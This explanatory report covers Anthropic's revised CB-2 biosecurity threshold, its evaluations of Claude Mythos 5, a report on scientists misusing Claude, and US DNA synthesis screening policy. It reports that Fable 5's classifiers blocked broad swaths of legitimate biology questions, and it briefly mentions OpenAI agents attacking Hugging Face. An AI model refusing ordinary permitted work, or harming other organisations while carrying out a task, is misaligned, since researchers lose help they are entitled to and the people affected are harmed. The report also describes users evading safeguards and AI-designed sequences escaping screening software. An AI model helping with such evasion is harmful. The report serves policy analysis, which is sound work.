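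Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Claude Mythos 5. The earlier definition covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks changes to companies' terms. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a critical review of another system card from that week, argued that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, because help now counts only if it replaces a world-leading specialist. The review also disputed the assumption that a shortage of such specialists is the only obstacle that matters. Anthropic's policy describes the change as a revision, while the system card describes it as a clarification.

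### The June judgement on Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

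The CB-1 tests hardly affected the outcome, because Anthropic would have classified Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary. A single low score was therefore unlikely to loosen the safeguards. The model scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average, and 77% and 91% on the two long virology tasks. The 77% was below both Anthropic's 80% mark and the score of the model's predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps worth points under the grading rubric, and did not think the model had become less capable.

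For CB-2, the strongest evidence came from an exercise in defending crops. Six biologists with doctorates, three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

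The exercise was small. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time, so the result is compatible with Anthropic's reading. But every team had the model, so nobody can tell whether specialists would have had an advantage without it, or how large it would have been. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. At eight hours a day, that is 580 hours, about 36 times as long as the teams took. This estimate is also an opinion, and the virologists who forecast Active Site's results had badly misjudged what people could do without AI.

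Anthropic's automated tests had better comparisons but covered a narrower skill. In one, the model had to use a small set of measurements to predict how well different RNA sequences would perform, and then design better ones. Its predictions were better than those of 90% of the 57 people who had taken the test, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best human participant. Anthropic considered such skills necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents.

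Specialists who questioned the model described it as the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a consultant. They also found serious weaknesses. It combined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones, tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and sometimes went ahead with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. In a separate trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

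Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 mainly because it lacked original ideas and showed poor judgement. Anthropic added that AI systems often do worse in real work than on tests, and that it had no way to test the model's designs in a laboratory. These doubts are reasonable, but the definition of CB-2 assumes a well-funded team with recent PhDs, which could test the designs and supply some of the judgement the model lacks. Anthropic also found that the model was most useful to people with more scientific expertise, so weaknesses that good scientists can correct are only a limited reason for reassurance.

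### Significant help below the threshold

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and materially increase their chances of developing a new biological weapon. This is consistent with its judgement on CB-2, because the revised threshold depends on whether a model can replace a rare specialist. A model can make an existing team of experts faster and more successful without meeting that threshold.

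This distinction may matter little for the overall risk. Suppose ten teams have the specialists they need, and each has a 10% chance of success. On average, one will succeed. If a model replaces the specialists and lets ten more teams try with the same chance, the average rises to two. A model that instead doubles the original teams' chances also raises the average to two, but only the first model would cross CB-2.

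Under the earlier definition, Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold, since Anthropic found that it could significantly help such teams. Critics could reasonably say that the company changed the threshold just before its model reached it. The revision might still have been right, because "significant help" is a vague standard that a good search engine might meet. But by changing the definition so close to the release, Anthropic made it harder for outsiders to separate a judgement about the model from one about the wording.

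Anthropic did not declare that Fable 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold, but this probably made little difference to the safeguards. The company still acted on its estimate of the danger by adding new classifiers that restricted advanced biological research, which is roughly what its plan for CB-2 requires. When the classifiers detected a request for such research in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

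The label mattered more for security. If Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, it would have had to say whether it met its own recommendation that well-resourced attackers be unlikely to steal the model. Anthropic admitted that a determined, highly capable state could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to the model without its safeguards, but it did not think such states were making this a priority. In 2025, Anthropic had defended a weaker security standard by arguing that stolen models were not a major part of the risk from amateurs. That argument does not hold for well-funded teams, particularly those backed by a state.

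Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic risk from new weapons low, but higher than for any previous model and significantly uncertain. In July, it similarly treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. On 1 September, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and gave the public version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, pointed out how much this conclusion depended on evaluations with human participants.

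### OpenAI's framework and the new laws

OpenAI published a new governance framework in May 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. OpenAI was also offering up to $50,000 to anyone who could find a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. The company had treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025, so the strength of those safeguards had become at least as important to its safety case as further testing of the models' biological capabilities.

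According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act now require developers of the most advanced models to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the Californian and European rules, which also uses CB-1 and CB-2. These assessments are therefore no longer purely voluntary, although Anthropic still writes its own thresholds. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US Congress has not passed a broad law on AI.

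### Five cases of possible misuse

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Most earlier evidence about AI and biological weapons came from tests and invented scenarios, but this report described real users. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, counted five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism new or stronger properties) on dangerous viruses.

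In one case, someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus better at spreading and at evading the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). The company said such work could help scientists develop vaccines and treatments but could also make the virus more dangerous.

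Anthropic said it had disrupted all five cases. It described the people involved as "working scientists" and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, did not say that they intended harm. Some press coverage was less careful, such as an ABC News article that opened with efforts by "bad actors". The users had got around Anthropic's safeguards, including its regional blocks, so Claude may have helped some of them before the company stepped in.

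According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" were associated with significant research that could be used for good or harm, and that these actors routinely evaded the company's controls. Anthropic did not present the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude had made worse.

None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos models. ABC News quotes Anthropic as saying that older models such as Claude Opus 4 were "well below" the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. If that is right, the cases show that trained scientists wanted Claude's help, but not that they got much from it. The report doesn't give a rate of misuse, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and did not try to count every case.

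The cases do not seem to have been the main reason for the new safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic announced the safeguards in June, three months before it published the report, and justified them with its tests of Mythos 5. In September it gave much the same reason, that it could no longer assure people its newest models were below the level of concern, and the cases mostly served as added public support. They may have influenced the decision privately, since the company had found some of them by June.

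### Warnings or ordinary research?

Experts disagreed about what the five cases meant. Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virology for Biosafety Now and favours stricter limits on it, collected many of their reactions from Science, the New York Times and other outlets. In his account, people from security and public health tended to see the cases as a warning, while academics tended to play them down. One person said there would not be five more warnings before something bad happened. Kristian Andersen, by contrast, called the work basic research.

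Kevin Esvelt, who devised the MIT classroom exercise in 2023, took a position between these two. He saw no evidence of an imminent attack, but he worried about AI that speeds up advanced biology in a country with fragile medical supply chains and falling trust in vaccines and health agencies. He would still be concerned even if all five scientists had good intentions.

Others doubted that AI had changed much. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, said that current chatbots had not transformed the threat, but that models specialised in biology could. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, saw no case in the report that required AI, but added that AI makes such methods accessible to more people. As with the 2023 demonstrations, there is no comparison group to show how much difference AI made.

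Wain-Hobson objected that all five users had tried to hide their identities and get around the safeguards, which he did not consider the behaviour of conscientious researchers. Such evasion is a fair reason for suspicion, but a scientist in a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude has to hide their location to use it even for harmless work. Evasion is therefore much stronger evidence that someone broke Anthropic's rules than that they wanted a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said it was impossible to tell whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about the researcher's publications, institution and funding, and whether the country had an active programme.

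A third group objected to the company's role. One professor worried that companies like Anthropic could decide that a type of research was dangerous and then "just shut it down". This worry overstates the power of a refusal, because a scientist can still write a grant application without Claude. But the objection will become stronger as researchers depend more on AI. A company that refuses to help also has no duty to explain its scientific reasoning or hear an appeal, whereas a public body might.

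Government policy is an incomplete alternative to company restrictions. In July 2026, the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research that covers plans to create dangerous organisms from computer designs. According to the Congressional Research Service, it generally does not prohibit research done purely on a computer unless an "entity of concern" takes part. A US policy also has little power over a scientist abroad with foreign funding, while Anthropic can refuse anyone who uses its model.

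Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that the most powerful models are being reviewed for national security risks. Anthropic's policy proposal, published in June, would make developers accountable to a government agency for testing their models and reducing catastrophic risks. Such an agency could set limits for every company, but someone would still have to decide which scientists should get help.

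### Trained scientists and thresholds for novices

CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold both concern AI help for people with basic training, who are still the main worry for many experts. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% of more than 100 national security experts surveyed thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of a biological weapon or would within two to three years. The respondents' main concern was that AI would make such weapons easier for less-skilled people and states to develop. The five cases, however, involved scientists who already had much of the skill needed.

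These users fit neither of Anthropic's thresholds well. A working virologist with an ordinary grant has far more than a basic technical background, but may lack the millions of dollars Anthropic envisions for CB-2 and may not need help from a world-leading specialist. A model could somewhat speed up the work of thousands of such people without crossing either threshold, and trials with novices wouldn't detect this effect.

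Safeguards aimed at novices work partly because beginners rarely have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for a known weapon. But trained scientists often have an innocent reason to ask how a virus spreads or evades immunity, and a classifier cannot reliably determine from the text alone whether such a request comes from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. Anthropic concluded that it would have to consider the user's account and institution, and keep records of conversations to find misuse.

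Identity checks can keep out people who lie about where they work, but a scientist at a real institution may pass and still plan research that others consider too dangerous. Koblentz's list of questions shows how much work it would take to judge such research properly, and a company could hardly do that for every biologist who wants to use its model.

### What legitimate research loses

Fable 5's classifiers covered far more of biology than the original ASL-3 classifiers, which focused on a narrow range of weapons. The blogger thezvi called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said it had prioritized broad coverage over precision to launch the model sooner. The August update removed most of the mistaken blocks, which suggests that many of the early blocks had done little for safety.

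A blocked user of Anthropic's apps still got an answer from Opus 4.8, so they were worse off only by the difference between the two models. Businesses and laboratories that used Claude through their own software got a refusal unless they had set up a replacement. Users also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to thezvi, which could be a problem for a laboratory with confidential results.

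If the graders in Anthropic's crop exercise were right, Mythos 5 saved each pair months of work on protecting food supplies. A biologist whom the classifiers wrongly block could lose some of that benefit. As the model improves, biologists lose more from each mistaken refusal, even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

By September, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program let approved people and organisations use Mythos 5.1 with looser biological safeguards. The program should help established laboratories most. A student, a small company or a scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve may have an equally good reason to use the model but find it harder or impossible to get approval.

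## DNA synthesis screening becomes US federal policy, 2024 to 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. Scientists with federal life-sciences funding, whether or not they use AI, will have to buy made-to-order nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) from certified suppliers. NSTM-6 replaced an April 2024 framework that the Biden administration wrote under its executive order on AI, which had first made screening a condition of federal funding. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but four months later he called for a stronger screening rule in an order about biological research.

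### The framework of April 2024

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its DNA synthesis screening framework on 29 April 2024. OSTP's official announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), describes it as a way to "manage the risks of AI" while gaining the benefits of synthetic biology.

The framework was applied through conditions on federal research grants, as the executive order had instructed, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. A company that wanted to sell to grant-funded customers had to check orders for sequences of concern, check the customers behind any order that contained one, and report orders that looked illegitimate, according to the framework text quoted by the DNA supplier Biosynthesis. *White House publishes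 framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary from the time, adds that suppliers had to keep records and meet some basic information security requirements.

Suppliers vouched for their own screening. They could post a statement on their website or give one to customers and funding agencies on request, using a template prepared by the CDC, the US public health agency. The statement alone did not show how carefully a company screened.

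The framework was meant to become stricter in two stages, described in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) against government lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins. From 13 October 2026, they would screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even those from organisms not on the lists. They would also need a way to detect when several short sequences could form a longer dangerous one.

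Short sequences are harder to screen without false alarms because harmless organisms share genetic material with dangerous relatives, and a short stretch gives the software less information to tell them apart. Few false alarms come from coincidence, since there are about 10^30 possible sequences of 50 nucleotides. The 2024 framework dealt with part of the false-alarm problem by letting suppliers exempt matching sequences that posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

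### A new president and a new order

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he withdrew the instruction that had created the framework. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) wrote in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the revocation called the framework's standing into question.

On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and called for stronger enforcement. It was also meant to extend screening to research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens.

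Trump had rejected Biden's AI order, but his new order kept the earlier goal for DNA screening almost word for word. In 2024, OSTP had wanted to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a group of researchers from universities, industry and government, strongly supported Trump's order and quoted the same phrase from it (EBRC, 2025).

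The 90 days ended on 3 August 2025 without a new framework. In a letter to OSTP about AI and biological risks, published in June 2026, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, asked whether the administration was considering tighter rules on DNA synthesis and what further authority it needed from Congress (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026). OSTP issued the replacement framework 15 months late.

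### Which rules applied in the meantime?

Published accounts differ on what was in force between May 2025 and November 2026. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) states that Trump's order had "countermanded" the funding requirements, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the administration "nixed" the framework. But Ram (2026) told lawyers in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, on 2 October 2026, that the stricter stage would begin on 13 October as planned.

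The government's notice does not fully support either account. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the health department, still displayed the framework in September 2026. According to a note on the page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, agencies "will revise or replace" the framework, and an update will follow once the new version is available. Some companies continued to follow the old version. In mid-2026, the DNA maker Twist Bioscience still attested in its *Regulatory and Quality Information* that it met all the framework's requirements.

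The accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the framework's official status from its practical effect. An order to replace a policy does not cancel it, so the 2024 framework probably remained official policy until November 2026. However, it could affect scientists only through the conditions that agencies attached to their grants. The first stage was due to start nine days before Trump ordered a replacement, and universities then had little reason to reorganise their purchasing around rules that the government had promised to change. The framework seems to have survived as a standard that some companies chose to meet, but not to have worked as a dependable federal requirement.

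The same probably applies to the stricter stage. Ram reported that 11 days before it was due to begin, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to carry it out. NSTM-6 replaced the framework 23 days after that date.

### What NSTM-6 changed

The table compares the two policies. Much of the information on NSTM-6 comes from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which has long campaigned for screening.

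| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | The same, explicitly including organisations that receive the money through another grantee |
| Minimum length screened | 200 nucleotides from April 2025, 50 planned from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who verifies suppliers | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST verifies the screening systems and tests suppliers |
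| Customer checks | For orders containing a sequence of concern, and for buyers of benchtop synthesizers | Suppliers must verify their customers |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Makers check that buyers are legitimate | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Reporting | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
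| Records | Suppliers keep records of orders | Suppliers keep records for at least eight years |
| Penalties | A condition of funding, without a comparable system of penalties | Immediate loss of funding, up to five years without eligibility, possible action for fraud |
| Dates | Issued 29 April 2024, stages due 26 April 2025 and 13 October 2026 | Issued 5 November 2026, full force in October 2027 |

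The biggest change is outside verification. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that identifies them, and run simulated attacks on suppliers and screening systems. This should make it harder for a company to qualify with software that misses dangerous orders.

The Biden administration had already planned the 50-nucleotide minimum for October 2026. NSTM-6 takes full effect a year later, so the delay in replacing the framework may have postponed the stricter limit.

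*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, describes the change as a move from voluntary screening to a firm requirement. That fairly describes what many laboratories will experience, though on paper the 2024 framework had already made screening a condition of funding. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

### How a supplier will handle an order

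Once NSTM-6 is in full force, a university laboratory with a federal grant, for example, will have to order genes from a company with "Adherent Supplier" status. That company must verify the customer's identity and run the sequence through a screener that NIST has checked. The screener may be the supplier's own or an outside company's.

Most orders should raise no concern, and the supplier can make the DNA, ship it and file the record. If the screener flags a sequence, it reports the order to the federal authorities. The supplier must also look into the order, because many laboratories study dangerous pathogens for good reasons. A clear explanation from a known laboratory may resolve the concern. If the concern remains, the supplier must also report the order. NIST will set standard procedures and deadlines for these reports.

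With a benchtop synthesizer, no outside company sees an order, so the machine must block each job until a verified screener authorises it. Some laboratories will be able to work offline for limited periods, under conditions that NIST has verified.

Universities also have a strong incentive to supervise their scientists' purchases and route them through approved suppliers. NSTM-6 ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so a university that takes federal money while breaking the rules could face a fraud case. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. According to Wang, Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects this oversight to give biosafety officers much more work.

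NSTM-6 puts these duties on suppliers and customers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not necessarily put any on developers of AI models or biological design tools. A developer can therefore release a tool that designs new sequences without having to tell the companies that screen for them.

### The AI evidence in the debate

An October 2025 study in *Science* gave policymakers more direct evidence about screening than the chatbot trials had. According to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers found that suppliers' screening software missed some protein sequences redesigned with AI. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the study appeared.

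The study showed that the software had a weakness, but not that anyone could have used that weakness to make a weapon. The researchers ran their tests on computers and did not establish that any of the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. A sequence that differs enough from the original to escape the software may also have lost the property that made the original harmful.

The study tested whether a biological design tool could make an existing safeguard less reliable, and did not measure uplift. Its result would matter even if chatbots gave beginners no help, because skilled people can use design tools too.

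The quick fixes worked against the tools and methods that the researchers had tested, but newer tools may expose other weaknesses. NIST has warned that AI could design sequences of concern that existing software cannot detect, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August 2026, *Science* published a study, also reported by the Hindustan Times, in which AI designed the complete genomes of 16 working viruses. Those viruses infect only bacteria, and the work could lead to new treatments, but the result makes it harder to argue that AI can design only individual proteins.

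AI companies also joined the campaign for screening. An *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June by the biotechnology news outlet GEN, called for mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders and for record-keeping. The signatories included life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, as did leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter.

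The AI executives' support is not strong evidence about the size of the danger, because the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers, and screening could reduce pressure for stricter rules on AI models. The DNA makers' signatures are stronger evidence because those companies would have to do the work, though they also had commercial reasons to want a rule that applied to everyone.

### How much did AI have to do with it?

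OSTP named AI as a reason for the 2024 framework, and the Congressional Research Service describes NSTM-6 as taking account of how AI and biology are converging. Between the two policies, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also included screening, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). These references concern AI's potential in general and do not link the rules to any particular test score or trial.

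The main idea in both policies was much older. Epstein and colleagues recount that in December 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended setting common screening standards and tying federal funding to the use of suppliers that met them. The White House did essentially this in 2024. An interagency group had instead preferred voluntary guidance, partly because the government could update it easily and would not need to set up a regulator.

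Federal interest in screening grew quickly from 2022. Mehta and Hopkins list three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, then 18 between 2022 and early 2026. They count a letter from a member of Congress the same as an executive order, so their list is a better measure of attention than of policy. Three of the 18 date from September and October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of these was a letter from Representative Anna Eshoo about biosecurity risks from AI, so AI had entered the debate before anyone published an uplift trial of a chatbot.

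Mehta and Hopkins think several developments together led to the federal screening policy. Scientists had shown that they could reconstruct viruses from published sequences, the Covid-19 pandemic had made politicians pay attention to biology, and AI had added a new threat. The industry's voluntary checks had also given officials a model to copy. This explanation is plausible, but it makes it hard to tell what would have happened without any one of these causes.

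The timing of these policies gives little sign that the size of the uplift measured in public studies influenced them. The White House published the 2024 framework three months after RAND and OpenAI had reported no statistically significant gain from chatbots. Trump signed Executive Order 14292 17 days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, so the activation cannot have prompted the order. In February 2026, Active Site reported that chatbots had not clearly helped novices complete its main laboratory tasks, and nine months later the government adopted a stricter policy. Officials may have seen other evidence in private.

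Concern about gain-of-function research had a more obvious influence on Executive Order 14292, which also led to a July 2026 policy on high-risk research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, naming "dangerous gain-of-function research" among the categories too risky to pursue. But DNA screening is a poor tool for stopping such work at an established laboratory, which would normally pass a customer check. The concern therefore better explains why Trump signed an order on biological research than why the order included screening.

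DNA suppliers wanted the same rules to apply to every company, which also explains part of the screening policy. In 2006, Blue Heron Biotech and six other companies formed a consortium to coordinate their security practices and lobby for sensible regulation. As DNA prices later fell, suppliers had less money to pay experts to review orders by hand, according to Epstein and colleagues. A company that skipped these checks could charge less. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), argues that mandatory screening would protect companies that already meet the standard, and the preamble to NSTM-6 makes a similar point about unfair competition.

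Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies may also welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. They suggest that specialised screening companies could help small suppliers comply without building their own systems.

AI probably most influenced when the government acted and how many people supported screening. Biden's AI order brought an old screening proposal into federal funding rules. ChinaTalk reports that biosecurity then "largely fell off" the Trump administration's agenda, and that AI incidents in 2026 made officials take the risks more seriously again. One of these incidents, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, had nothing to do with biology. If such incidents helped revive the screening policy, general alarm about AI mattered more than any measurement of biological uplift. Anthropic's report on five cases of possible misuse came out eight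 weeks before NSTM-6, but by then the policy was more than a year overdue.

### What the critics say

The most important criticism is that NSTM-6 does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The rule in the 2023 order had the same gap. NSTM-6 can therefore hinder a lone attacker without a federal grant only if suppliers also screen their private customers.

Some suppliers will probably screen orders from all customers, because running one system for everyone may be simpler than sorting them by funding source. NSTM-6 encourages this, and Esvelt hopes it will happen. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that nothing requires it, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy also falls short of Executive Order 14292's aim of extending screening beyond federally funded research.

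Esvelt also worries about fragments below the 50-nucleotide minimum, which suppliers do not have to screen. One reply is that turning such fragments into a working pathogen would take considerable skill. Epstein and colleagues report that some biosecurity professionals made this point about short sequences years ago. The argument is reasonable for today's novices but weaker for trained scientists, and it would also weaken if AI started to help with laboratory work. A lower minimum would catch more but also produce more false alarms.

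Older benchtop synthesizers are another gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the new requirements apply only to new machines, while many older ones are already in use. NSTM-6 encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but does not require them to. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, federal guidance before NSTM-6 asked makers to sell their machines' special chemicals only to legitimate users, and this applied even to people who had not been checked when they got their machines. That could limit misuse of some older machines if their owners cannot get suitable chemicals elsewhere.

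NIST may also lack the money to carry out its duties, which are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in a short time, and the policy is due to take full effect within 340 days of its release, or by about 11 October 2027. NIST has been working on screening standards since at least 2024, and Mehta and Hopkins think reliable ways to test screening software are emerging. But if NIST cannot verify enough screeners in time, the government will have to delay the requirement, accept weaker checks or leave scientists with too few approved suppliers.

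Gronvall's broader criticism is that an attacker may not need synthetic DNA. She supports screening as one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines, hospitals and other preparations for a pandemic, whether natural or deliberate. These preparations would help if screening failed.

An American funding rule alone will not make screening common around the world. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. This is compatible with ChinaTalk's estimate that firms with about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen, because a few large firms can have most of the capacity. Some smaller suppliers may also screen without advertising it.

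Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases. They think US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. That estimate assumes rules for the entire US market. NSTM-6 covers only federally funded buyers, so it should affect fewer orders.

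The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous sequence, a supplier picked at random would have a 72% chance of catching it. Sentinel also wants legitimate scientists to still get DNA cheaply and easily, and attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. A public list of certified suppliers could help attackers work that out, unless nearly every supplier qualified.

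### Bills to cover everyone

Congress could require every supplier in the US market to screen. In January 2026, senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers check orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, and require the government to review its scattered powers over biosecurity and start filling the gaps in them.

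The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. It appears to be the one ChinaTalk attributes to Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan and describes as narrower than the Senate's. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two bills into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

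A law would also be harder to reverse. A president can change NSTM-6 without Congress, as Trump did with Biden's AI order, and suppliers may hesitate to invest in systems to comply with rules that could soon change again. NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years, which should help it keep up with technology but does not prevent a future administration from reversing it.

Support from both parties and from major DNA companies improves the bills' chances, but Congress has been passing few laws. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 would have to be reintroduced. Legislators in California and New York have proposed state rules, which could push suppliers towards screening all their customers, though different requirements in each state would make compliance harder.

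### The UK and the European Union

The UK published screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. The guidance is voluntary and, unlike the US policies, does not make screening a condition of research funding. The AI Biosecurity Lab that the UK government launched in October 2026 could improve the evidence on AI-related risks, but it does not require screening.

The European Commission proposed a broader rule in December 2025. Its Biotech Act would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union, so it would cover private buyers, whom NSTM-6 leaves out. National governments would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027, the year NSTM-6 is due to take full effect.
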